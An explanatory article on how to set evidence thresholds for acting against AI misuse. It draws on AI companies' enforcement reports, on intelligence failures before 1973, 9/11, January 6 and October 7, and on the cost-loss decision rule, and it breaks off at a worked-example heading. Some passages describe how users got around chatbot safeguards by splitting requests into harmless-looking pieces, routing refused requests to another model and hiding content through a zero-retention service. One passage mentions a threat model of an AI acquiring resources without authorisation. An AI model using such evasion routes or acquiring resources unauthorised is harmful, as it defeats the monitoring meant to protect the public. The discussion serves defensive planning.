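# How to set triggers for protective action when evidence of AI misuse is uncertain or non-specific

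## What a trigger is and why evidence of AI misuse is often non-specific

In emergency planning, a trigger is a rule, set in advance, that links a kind or amount of evidence to a protective action. A protective action is any measure that prevents or limits harm. Health authorities have triggers for epidemics, and armed forces have them for attacks. Since 2023, the developers of the largest AI models have written their own, some covering what people do with a model and others covering what the model itself could do.

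Suppose a company running an AI chatbot notices that a user has spent a week asking how certain viruses pass between animals and where laboratories buy their supplies. The user may be a doctoral student, a novelist or someone who means to hurt people, and has not mentioned a victim or a date. The company can do nothing, ask an employee to read the conversations, suspend the account, or call the police. Without a trigger, whoever is on duty has to decide each case from scratch, with incomplete information and no agreed standard for how worried to be.

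### The parts of a trigger

Whoever writes a trigger has to specify in advance what staff will look for, how strong the evidence must be, who decides, what action follows, and when that action ends.

Staff look for indicators, which are signs defined in advance as suggesting a threat. An observation that matches an indicator is called an indication. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors that watch for suspicious biological activity across all products running the company's most advanced models. When an exchange looks unsafe, the system blocks the answer and starts an automated review, and people join in where needed. Many written thresholds lack usable indicators. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which supports fixing thresholds in advance, faults current ones for naming intolerable outcomes without any robust way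 to measure them. For example, "Act if the model could help cause a catastrophe" doesn't specify what an employee should look for.

The standard of proof is the degree of confidence that an action requires, and it can differ from one action to the next. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI banned accounts but did not notify the police, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. The company said that it reports conversations when it identifies an "imminent and credible" risk of harm. The messages therefore met its standard for a ban but not its standard for a police report. Bans have to rest on a lower standard, if only because there are so many of them. Anthropic's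 *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds, or nearly 8,000 a day, and few of those bans can have followed a full investigation.

US law does not generally oblige AI companies to tell the authorities about such requests, so the company chooses between review, suspension and a report. More senior people make decisions about whole models. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership on high-risk launches, and a board committee oversees the result. In government, it is less clear who should act, so even timely evidence may not lead to action. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a US official who receives an alarming report about an AI system and does not know whom to tell, or tells a superior who lacks the background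 to see why it matters.

The action need not be drastic. OpenAI's measures range from blocking an answer, through automated and human review, to suspension, further investigation of the user and, "in egregious cases", a report to law enforcement. This is a graded response, a set of actions ordered by severity, each with its own threshold. Each threshold depends on how much harm the action would do if it were mistaken and how much harm a missed threat would do.

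Finally, the action needs a way to end. Reviewers may dismiss a flag as low risk. A user who has lost an account can appeal, and OpenAI promises in *Our commitment to community safety* to review such appeals. Costlier actions, such as halting a training run, leave no suspended user to appeal, so the designer has to write down what finding or date would end them.

Triggers of this kind exist, or have been proposed, in four places:

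- For users, a pattern of messages leads a company to review, suspend or report an account.
- For models, test results lead a developer to add safeguards or hold back a release, whoever the eventual users may be.
- For runaway systems, signs such as an AI system acquiring outside resources without authorisation, one of the threat models in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), lead its operator to isolate it or shut it down.
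- For states, an event that crosses a "red-line" agreed in advance leads a government to activate an emergency plan or alert other governments.

A state cannot simply adopt the companies' rules. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that a developer's thresholds trigger only the developer's own measures.

### Three kinds of doubt

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a May 2026 case much like the chatbot example above. An automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger biological properties. The filter had blocked every exchange on the subject, but staff looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found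 a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told the New York Times reporter Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Research of this type can lead to vaccines, and the company stated that it did not assert any intent to harm. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, went well beyond the company's reading of the same evidence, calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

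The doubt here is about whether a threat exists. A specific warning identifies at least one of the target, means, time or perpetrator, while non-specific evidence identifies none of them reliably. The grant application named a virus and an institute, but as the subject and address of a research project, and it was unclear whether either was part of an attack.

Doubt about who is responsible is a separate matter. Attribution is the judgement of who or what caused an event, with a stated degree of confidence, and it can fail even when the danger is clear. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user had Claude draft a specification for a system that aims and times anti-torpedo weapons. The military purpose was clear. Anthropic assessed that the user was based in China and had links to a defence manufacturer, but could not attribute the work to a specific entity, and banned the account anyway. An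 account also may not represent one person. One that produced a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, turned out to be a relay through which a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators used to treat skill as a clue to identity, because only states could run certain operations. Anthropic's investigators no longer rely on it in cyber cases, because lone individuals with AI tools now sustain campaigns that once took many skilled operators.

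The remaining doubt is whether past cases are any guide to new ones. Davis (2003), in an essay on warning for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, described how analysts rely on "normal theory", their understanding of how things usually work in their field. This works well until something unprecedented happens. In September 1962, US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba, partly because analysts did not know how badly informed Khrushchev was about American warnings.

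There is little normal theory to rely on with AI. Anthropic believes that no private company had publicly shared evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform before Anthropic's September 2026 report, so outsiders had no record of earlier cases with known outcomes. The models also change. Tests of Anthropic's 2025 models clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but the company no longer gives that assurance for its current models. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its own assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

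### Why AI misuse tends to raise all three

Lawful and harmful requests often look alike. A question about how a virus evades immunity reads the same whether the person asking wants to weaken the virus or strengthen it. People with something to hide know this and phrase their requests to look lawful. Anthropic observed that openly stating murderous intent often suggests a person is not very sophisticated, so a trigger that requires stated intent will tend to miss more capable people. People may also sincerely believe that their harmful work is benign. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive science.

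Users can also split a project into harmless-looking pieces, so that the evidence of misuse appears only across several conversations. One buyer of restricted goods for Russian defence customers asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each "individually mundane". In a different case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less well once the user spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

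A partial remedy is to assess the person asking instead of the question. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* gives fuller answers on dual-use biology (work that can serve good or harmful ends) to institutions whose safety and security controls the company has checked. This helps with researchers who apply, but the company learns nothing from it about students or novelists who never would.

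Each company sees only its own users. The chikungunya platform had a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic could see refusals, and the competitor could see requests without any history. The platform also reached Claude through a service that retains no data, which hid the content. Governments are in some ways worse placed. According to a passage in Anthropic's report that KEYT quoted, AI providers have a view of real-world use that governments lack.

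The harm also happens off the platform. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. Anthropic inferred that the test had failed when the group came back within hours to ask what had gone wrong. If the launch had succeeded, the group might not have asked. It had also already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so a ban could not remove all of its capability.

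Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's account of its own enforcement. The company withheld the names of the biological researchers, their institutions and their countries, which protects people who may be innocent but also prevents outsiders from checking its suspicions. The report is good evidence that ambiguous cases occur, but it cannot show how common they are, because Anthropic selected notable and new cases.

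### False alarms, misses, base rates and lead time

A false alarm is action taken when there was no threat, and it harms people like the vaccine researcher who loses a tool. A miss is a failure to act when there was a threat, and it harms the attacker's victims. Volz reported that Anthropic accepted the risk of false alarms in its biological cases because the consequences of missing malicious activity could be severe. The company may never learn whether the chikungunya ban was a false alarm. This is common with protective action, because the absence of harm afterward doesn't show whether harm would have occurred without the action.

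The base rate is the share of examined cases that are real threats. When it is very low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose ten accounts in a million are dangerous, and software flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about ten dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct.

Real reviews can look much like this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic responded when it discovered the gap. It ran a Claude model over every human message from the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts,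 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose. Contractors are not the general public, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary accounts, but it gives a sense of how much harmless material a search for rare threats brings up.

Pressure to avoid missing real misuse favors more sensitive triggers. In *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (Axios, 2025), OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" was enough for biological misuse, and that the company needed near perfection. A company that pursued this by suspending every flagged account would also suspend a great many scientists. Mild first steps, such as blocking an answer or looking more closely, make a high rate of false alarms tolerable.

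Lead time is the time a protective action needs before it takes effect, and whether it is short enough depends on the speed of the threat. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A researcher working on bird flu, by contrast, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A two-day human review would be useful in the second case but too late in the first. Some actions have to come before any misuse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can "unrelease" them, as Wasil and colleagues noted.

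### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services have long separated two kinds of warning, and the distinction also applies well to AI misuse. Tactical warning, as Davis defined it, concerns who will carry out a particular attack, on what target, when and how, and aims to block it. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a danger. It rests on inference, comes well before signs of any one incident, and helps officials decide what to prepare for. Small Wars Journal noted that, by this definition, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 were tactical surprises. Before Pearl Harbor, for example, the US government had long known about Japan's ambitions in the Pacific.

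Davis compared the strategic case to that of a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come. Good lighting deters some burglars, strong locks stop others, and an alarm makes anyone who gets in leave sooner. The homeowner can take these precautions without knowing who will come or when, but has to pay for them even though a burglary may never happen, and perhaps put up with ridicule from the rest of the household.

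Much of the evidence about AI misuse is strategic in this sense. The fact that virologists in several countries want covert access to American models is a reason to strengthen the models' safeguards, but not grounds for arresting any one virologist. OpenAI took the same view in 2025, before its models had reached the level of biological capability that worried it, and rejected waiting to "see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards.

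The older expectation is that vague warnings will become more specific. *Strategic Warning*, an article on the CIA's website, traces the belief, which has strongly influenced American thinking, that evidence accumulates as an attack approaches, so that intelligence will give its most definite judgement in the last days or hours. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, describes the expected sequence as strategic warning, then ambiguous warning, then unambiguous tactical warning, and argues that stages of this sequence have repeatedly been missing. Davis pointed out that even a sound tactical warning may not move officials who remember earlier ones that came to nothing. A company or government that applies the credible and imminent standard to every protective action, including those that impose little burden, is relying on the whole sequence to occur in time.

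## What has happened when action waited for specific warning

Official inquiries have found that officials had warnings before four attacks but held back because the evidence did not seem definite enough. The attacks were the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973, al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In each case, officials could have taken some protective action without knowing the attackers' exact plan.

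### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. Israel's defence depended on reservists, who needed time to report and deploy. The Director of Military Intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, had assured the army that he could warn of an all-out war early enough for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the war, found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had based its plans on his promise, and had not worked out in detail how its regular forces would hold both fronts against a surprise attack.

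Before the 1973 war, Israeli Military Intelligence read the evidence through an assumption known as "the conception", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. In the days before the war, analysts received many warning reports and knew that the forces along the front lines were larger than ever before, but they explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as another exercise. In practice the conception worked as a standard of proof, because no number of troops could count as a sign of war while Egypt lacked the aircraft. One intelligence officer who warned that Syria would attack was reprimanded, as Keinon reported in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

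On Friday 5 October the analysts began to lose confidence, but they still rated war as a "low probability". At about 4.30 on Saturday morning, Ze'ira reported new intelligence that the attack would come at 6 p.m. that day. The attack came at 2 p.m., so the army had less than ten hours for a call-up it had expected to be orderly.

The Agranat Commission concluded that the Chief of Staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the beginning of the week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to those facing them. It also concluded that he should have recommended an extensive mobilisation by Friday morning at the latest, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This standard is based on the enemy's capabilities, which Israel could observe, rather than its intentions, which were very hard to discover. Two days before the attack, at least 93% of Egypt's own officers did not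 know it was coming, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*.

Even a partial call-up of reservists is expensive. It would have been cheaper for Ze'ira to use his further means of gathering intelligence, which might have supplied missing information. The Commission criticised him for "exaggerated caution" in not using them.

### The United States, summer 2001

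In the spring and summer of 2001, US officials received a surge of reports that al-Qaeda was planning something very large. The 9/11 Commission, in *The System Was Blinking Red*, found that the reports contained few specifics about time, place, method or target, and that most pointed to attacks overseas.

The United States took substantial action abroad but changed very little at home. The State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and US Central Command raised protection for its troops in six countries to the highest level. On 2 July the FBI told federal, state and local agencies that it had no information indicating a credible threat of an attack in the United States, although it could not rule one out. It asked them to "exercise extreme vigilance" but suggested no specific measures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have ordered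 new security procedures, but none of its few orders that summer tightened airport checkpoints or security on aircraft. After a briefing on 5 July, an immigration official asked for a summary to send to her field offices but never received one.

On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and the New York office about the number of people of interest to investigators who were attending flight schools in Arizona. He suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to the United States for aviation training. He asked headquarters to compile a list of flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek authority to obtain visa information on applicants. These steps were mostly desk work, and none required anyone to believe that an attack was coming. Headquarters acted on none of them, and no manager there saw the memo before 11 September.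 In *Foresight — and Hindsight*, the 9/11 Commission added that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never drawn up indicators for attacks using aircraft, such as suspects learning to fly large jets, so nobody was looking for reports like this one.

A month later, on 15 August, a flight school near Minneapolis called the FBI about a student named Zacarias Moussaoui. He had no pilot's licence, had paid $8,000 to $9,000 in cash, and wanted only to learn how to take off and land a Boeing 747. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2004) describes what happened next. A headquarters supervisor suggested watching Moussaoui to learn more about his contacts, but the Minneapolis agent on the case did not want him to have another lesson. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui on 16 August solely because he had overstayed his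 permitted time in the country. The arrest was a protective action taken on incomplete evidence, and it worked because it did not require proof of a plot.

The search of his laptop did depend on proof. Headquarters considered the evidence too weak for a criminal warrant, so the agents turned to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed a court to authorise a search if there was probable cause to believe that a person was an agent of a foreign power, such as a terrorist group. Probable cause means a "fair probability" based on all the circumstances, and does not require direct evidence.

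Headquarters applied a stricter test than this. The supervisor told Minneapolis to link Moussaoui to a "recognized foreign power", office shorthand for a group the government had already named to the court in an earlier case. The law did not require this. The Justice Department lawyer who oversaw these applications told the Inspector General's office that as few as two people could count as a foreign power. The supervisor also wrote that Moussaoui had to be an "integral part" of a terrorist organisation, when it would have been enough to show that he was working for one or on its behalf.

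Headquarters staff also considered the facts one at a time, found an innocent explanation for each, and set it aside. When an imam mentioned jihad to Moussaoui's companion on the telephone, the companion replied, "Don't talk about that now." The companion had also written a will. No lawyer ever saw the whole file. The French authorities had connected Moussaoui to a rebel leader in Chechnya, and the Minneapolis office spent much of its remaining time trying to tie the Chechen rebels to al-Qaeda. The congressional Joint Inquiry into the attacks concluded in *Abridged Findings and Conclusions* that this effort was wasted because both headquarters and the Minneapolis office had misunderstood the legal standard.

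Earlier events help explain the stricter test. In September 2000 the Justice Department had told the court of errors in about 75 applications. The court later banned one FBI supervisor from appearing before it, and the department opened an investigation that agents feared would damage their careers. In June 2001 the supervisor who later handled the Moussaoui request warned the Minneapolis agent that "a few folks" were "looking for scalps". Agents therefore took a much greater personal risk by submitting a weak application than by submitting nothing. Staff could apply any trigger more strictly than it is written, because they follow the version of a rule that they expect to be judged by.

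Better evidence arrived on 13 September, when Britain told the United States that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan. The FBI had asked for British help on 21 August, but British officials had not treated the request as a priority among their many other terrorism inquiries.

### The US Capitol, January 2021

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. The attack contributed to at least nine deaths, according to *Planned in Plain Sight*, a review of the warnings by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023). Law enforcement agencies had already identified domestic terrorism as the country's most persistent and lethal terrorist threat, so they had strategic warning.

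The tactical evidence was also fairly detailed. In December 2020, an informant told the FBI that members of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, would be in Washington for the certification and that their "plan is to literally kill people", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, Homeland Security ignored huge amount of intelligence before Jan. 6 riot* (2023). Social media users called on others to come armed and storm the Capitol. The social network Parler sent posts to the FBI, including one whose author wrote that nobody should be surprised "if we take" the Capitol, as PBS reported in *FBI, Homeland Security ignored massive amount of intelligence before Jan. 6*.

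These warnings were specific. They named a building and a date, and the December tip named a group. The FBI still said repeatedly that there were no credible threats. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the committee, blamed a "failure of imagination" about whether anyone could breach the Capitol. Officials seem to have judged the threats by how likely a breach felt. Nothing like it had happened in living memory, so more detail would not necessarily have made the threats more believable.

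Some officials were privately much more worried than the official position suggested. On the morning of 5 January, the head of intelligence at the FBI's Washington field office urged colleagues to join a call because the next day had "huge potential to be a hot mess", according to *A New Senate Report Undermines FBI Excuses About Jan. 6* (Jurecic and Reynolds, 2023).

The easiest action for the agencies was to write down what they knew and send it to the police forces guarding the building. According to *Peters Report Finds Significant Intelligence Failures by FBI and DHS*, the FBI issued only two limited documents of raw intelligence, both on the night before the attack, and the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security issued nothing specific to 6 January. Some officials said that they lacked the authority to monitor public posts, but the Senate committee's staff concluded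 that they had it. This account comes from one party's staff, although much of it rests on the agencies' own messages and documents.

### Israel, October 2023

In February 2025, the Israeli army released partial findings from its inquiries into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and journalists have since published more. JNS reported in *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* that the first signs of the attack appeared at about 9 p.m. on 6 October, nine and a half hours before Hamas crossed the border. They included preparations for rocket fire, operatives entering tunnels, and people in Gaza activating dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would help anyone planning to operate inside Israel.

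The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, sent a message saying that the SIM cards, together with other signs, "could point to Hamas offensive activity". Its agents then discounted them because a similar number had come into use at the same time a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). But the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, later said in The National's *Intelligence experts discuss bitter aftermath of Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2025) that earlier activations had been on a smaller scale. If he was right, the comparison was a reason for more concern that night.

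Officers could also explain the activity as a whole as an exercise, or as preparation for an attack that Hamas expected from Israel. A Military Intelligence investigation quoted by Israel Hayom (2026) found that staff had tried to clarify the signs but had not formed a clear picture. A belief that Hamas did not want war lay behind this. DW reported that planners had prepared for a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, whereas Hamas had more than 60 routes.

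The signs did not reach the threshold for an official attack alert, and commanders decided not to tell the soldiers about them, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. This was partly because a visible reaction by the army might have shown Hamas that Israel was watching the SIM cards. The Shin Bet also warned that Hamas might strike first if it mistook Israeli precautions for preparations to attack. In a call at about 4 a.m., Halevi asked for measured action only, as Ilnai (2024) reported in *Revealed*. Nobody from the Intelligence Directorate was on the call.

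Israel National News' *October 7 invasion* lists steps that the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, raised that night but the army did not carry out, including sending up surveillance drones, moving attack helicopters to another base, raising the alert level of the air defences and adding an Iron Dome anti-rocket battery. The air defences collapsed in the first minutes of the attack. Ynet's *Despite IDF warning of rocket strike, Nova party not shut down* reports that nobody closed the Nova music festival either, although there were signs of coming rocket fire. At 4.30 a.m. the head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a team went south to prepare for a possible infiltration, but it was far too small for the attack that followed.

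Secrecy and the fear of provoking Hamas were real reasons to avoid moving tanks, but they do not explain all of the inaction. The offices of the prime minister and the defence minister received word during the night, but the military secretaries did not wake either minister, even though doing so would have revealed nothing to Hamas.

The Center for Israel Education (2025) pointed out that the army's first three findings about this attack match those of the Agranat Commission about the 1973 attack, fifty years earlier. Both found that Israel had underestimated the enemy's intentions and capabilities, missed warning signs and been unprepared to fight.

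### Wohlstetter, Betts and Dahl on why warnings fail

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in cases like these. In the best-known explanation, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) argued that the United States had received signals of the Japanese attack, but that they were buried in "noise", a much larger mass of irrelevant and misleading information. On this account, the obvious remedy is better analysis.

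Richard Betts was sceptical of this remedy. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous and every reform that corrects one mistake makes another more likely. For example, an agency that reports every suspicion will catch more attacks, but its readers will soon stop paying attention. Betts therefore advised governments to plan on being surprised.

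In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl of the US Naval Postgraduate School compared failures to prevent surprise attacks with cases where governments succeeded. He concluded that prevention needs precise, tactical intelligence and decision-makers who are willing to listen to it, and he rejected the idea that the main problem is noise or a lack of imagination. Leaders often ask for strategic intelligence, but Dahl found that it is generally non-specific and creates little urgency to act.

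If Dahl is right, the people responsible for acting on triggers based on non-specific evidence probably won't act. Parts of the four cases support him. In 1973, Israel's prime minister ordered full mobilisation only after a warning named the day and the hour. In 2001, a threat against the embassy in Yemen quickly led to its closure, while vaguer warnings about the United States led to almost nothing.

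Other parts fit less well, because the fleet that left Bahrain and the troops in six countries were responding to reports with few specifics. Roger Cressey, a White House official, gave the 9/11 Commission a different explanation for the contrast with the response at home. Agencies working overseas had experience of such threats and a "playbook" for them, while the domestic agencies had no plan and nobody told them to write one. The overseas reports were also somewhat more specific about the region at risk, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from the playbook. Still, the contrast suggests that people can act on vague evidence if they already know what to do.

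The Capitol attack is a problem for Dahl's theory because the warnings were quite precise and still had little effect. He could reply that the decision-makers were unreceptive, which his theory allows for. But observers usually judge how receptive officials were by whether they acted, and by that measure no failure to act on a precise warning could count against the theory.

Officers had picked out the right signals by 9 p.m. on the evening before the 7 October attack and discussed them for much of the night, so noise was not the main difficulty. In 1973, analysts had also noticed the troops and explained them away. Wohlstetter's account better fits the summer of 2001, when an agent in Phoenix, an office in Minneapolis and officials in Washington each had a piece of the evidence and did not know about the other pieces. Even then, on 22 August, a printed copy of the Phoenix memo reached the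 headquarters analyst working on the Moussaoui case, and she showed it to nobody. Three of the four FBI lawyers consulted about Moussaoui told the Inspector General's office that they would have responded differently if they had seen it.

Betts's advice would have helped in all four cases, because it does not depend on anyone reading the signs correctly. An Israeli plan for holding the borders without reservists, or an American plan for a domestic terrorist threat, would have been useful whatever the analysts believed. Dahl's findings also support deciding in advance. If officials rarely feel they must act on vague evidence, it is better to settle the response beforehand than to decide when a warning arrives.

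### Hindsight and the warnings that came to nothing

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events. Those who had been told how an event ended judged that ending to have been more likely than people who had not been told, and they were largely unaware that this knowledge had influenced them. Members of an official inquiry, and people who read its findings, also know the outcome and are prone to the same bias.

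The choice of cases adds to the problem. *Early Warning Revisited*, a paper on the Israeli army's website, notes that research on strategic surprise has relied mainly on analyses of intelligence failures. Periods when nothing happened do not get public inquiries. The four cases therefore show that waiting for specific warning can be disastrous, but not how often similar signs led to nothing. A designer needs to know that to estimate how many false alarms a trigger would produce.

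The 9/11 Commission could not say whether the threat reports of summer 2001 had anything to do with the attacks of 11 September. It doubted that acting on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, because the agent who wrote it was worried about bombs on aircraft and had not imagined suicide pilots. The headquarters analyst who printed the memo later pointed out that thousands of Middle Eastern men were attending American flight schools at the time. The FBI was also running about 70 investigations that it considered related to Bin Laden. *Abridged Findings and Conclusions* concedes that "no one will ever know what might have happened" if the missed connections had been made.

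In each case, officials had also seen earlier warnings that no attack followed. Counterterrorism staff expected an attack on 4 July 2001, and none came. They kept the alert in place, but by the end of July the reports of a near-term attack had stopped. Egypt had held military exercises before 1973 without going to war, and people in Gaza had activated SIM cards before 2023 without an invasion following.

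A warning can be right even if no attack follows, because the attackers may have postponed. In July 2001, intelligence indicated that Bin Laden had delayed his plans but not abandoned them. According to Ynet, Hamas intended to attack during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 and then at Passover in 2023, but postponed both times. The SIM card activations that reassured the Shin Bet in 2023 had a precedent in the autumn of 2022, close to the first of these dates. The inquiries do not settle whether the earlier activation was routine or part of preparations for an attack that Hamas then put off. Officials who treat every quiet outcome as a false alarm may learn to ignore signs of a real attack.

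One way to reduce hindsight bias is to ask whether each action would have been reasonable if no attack had followed. Compiling a list of flight schools would have taken a few weeks of clerical work, and sending a bulletin to the Capitol's police would have taken less, so failing to take either step looks like poor judgment whatever happened later. Mobilising Israeli reservists for every Egyptian exercise is much harder to defend, and a reader who did not know about the war might well have sided with the analysts. The Agranat Commission partly answered this objection by relying on data that the Chief of Staff already had and on a deployment larger than in any earlier exercise.

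### "Shields Up": precautions without a specific threat

In February 2022, as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a notice called "Shields Up" (reprinted by HSToday as *Shields Up*). CISA said there were no "specific credible threats to the U.S. homeland", but recommended that organisations of every size strengthen their defences in case Russia widened the conflict.

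In July 2001 the FBI had also announced that it knew of no credible domestic threat but could not rule one out. It asked for vigilance without explaining what that meant. In 2022 CISA attached a list of actions to its notice, starting with checks on remote and administrator access to an organisation's network. The evidence was just as vague about targets and timing as in 2001, but a network manager who read the notice would have known what to do next.

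CISA's director, Jen Easterly, publicly explained the agency's reasoning on 18 February, saying that American networks were part of a global system and that an attack thousands of miles away could affect them, as MeriTalk reported. The advice went to every possible victim, so nobody had to predict which one would be attacked. CISA had also spent several months working with the operators of critical infrastructure, so they had some preparation before the notice arrived. The health department issued its own version for hospitals and other health organisations (HHS, *CISA Issues 'Shields Up' Notice*, 2022). After the invasion began, CISA repeated the message in firmer terms and still reported no specific, credible threat, according to Sidley's *U.S. Government Issues Warning of Threat Against U.S. Critical Infrastructure*.

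It is hard to tell how much the notice helped. Organisations were free to ignore it, and if Russia did less damage to American networks than CISA feared, the reason could have been better defences or Russian restraint. The decision was easier than those of 1973 or 2023 because secure logins protect a company against ordinary criminals as well as Russian intelligence, so the work would not have been wasted if Russia had done nothing. The organisations also bore most of the cost. A government would have needed a much stronger justification to call up reservists or close airports on the same evidence.

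## How to set the threshold from probabilities and costs

A more burdensome precaution needs stronger evidence, and weather forecasters worked out a century ago how to express this in numbers. Their rule gives an action threshold, the probability of a threat above which acting should do more good than harm.

### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, and L the loss if it is real and nobody acts. Acting costs C, whether or not the threat is real, and prevents a share e of the loss. C includes staff time, money and harm to innocent people.

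Without action, the expected loss is pL. With action, C is certain and part of the loss is still at risk, so the expected total is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is the better choice when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL).

The threshold is the cost of the action divided by the loss it would avert if the threat were real. For example, a $1,000 precaution that would avert half of a $100,000 loss is worth taking if the probability that the threat is real is above 2%. If an action costs more than the loss it could avert, its threshold is above 100% and no evidence can justify it.

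Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this "cost-loss model" to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In its simplest form, the action gives complete protection, so e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. Richardson also derives the general form, in which protection is partial. He lists C/L ratios that researchers had estimated for real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At a ratio of 0.125, a road authority should send out its lorries when the chance of ice reaches one in eight, even though seven out of eight trips made at that probability would be unnecessary.

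Some costs arise only when the action is a mistake. Suspending a vaccine researcher does harm, while suspending a real attacker may do none. If a mistaken action costs F and a correct one costs nothing, the threshold becomes F/(F + eL). *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on how security staff sort through alerts, uses this version with e equal to 1. It assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. For rare and very harmful events, the two versions give almost the same threshold.

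### Why cheap actions deserve low thresholds

If two actions avert the same share of a loss and one costs a tenth as much, the less costly one is justified at a tenth of the probability. This is the reason for a graded response. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors already work this way. They may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

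A mistaken action tends to do less harm if it can be reversed. A researcher who wins an appeal and gets an account back after two days has lost two days of work, but a police search of the same person's home can't be undone.

Some precautions, such as secure logins, are useful even if there is no threat, and the designer should subtract this benefit from C. If the benefit is larger than the cost, C is negative and the precaution is worth taking even without evidence of a threat.

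A low-cost action can still need a high threshold if it prevents little harm. Sending a warning message to every suspicious user costs almost nothing, but if it deters only one attacker in a thousand, e is 0.001 and the threshold is a thousand times higher than for a measure with the same cost that always works. Designers often know more about an action's cost than about how much harm it prevents, so e deserves at least as much attention as C.

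### A worked example

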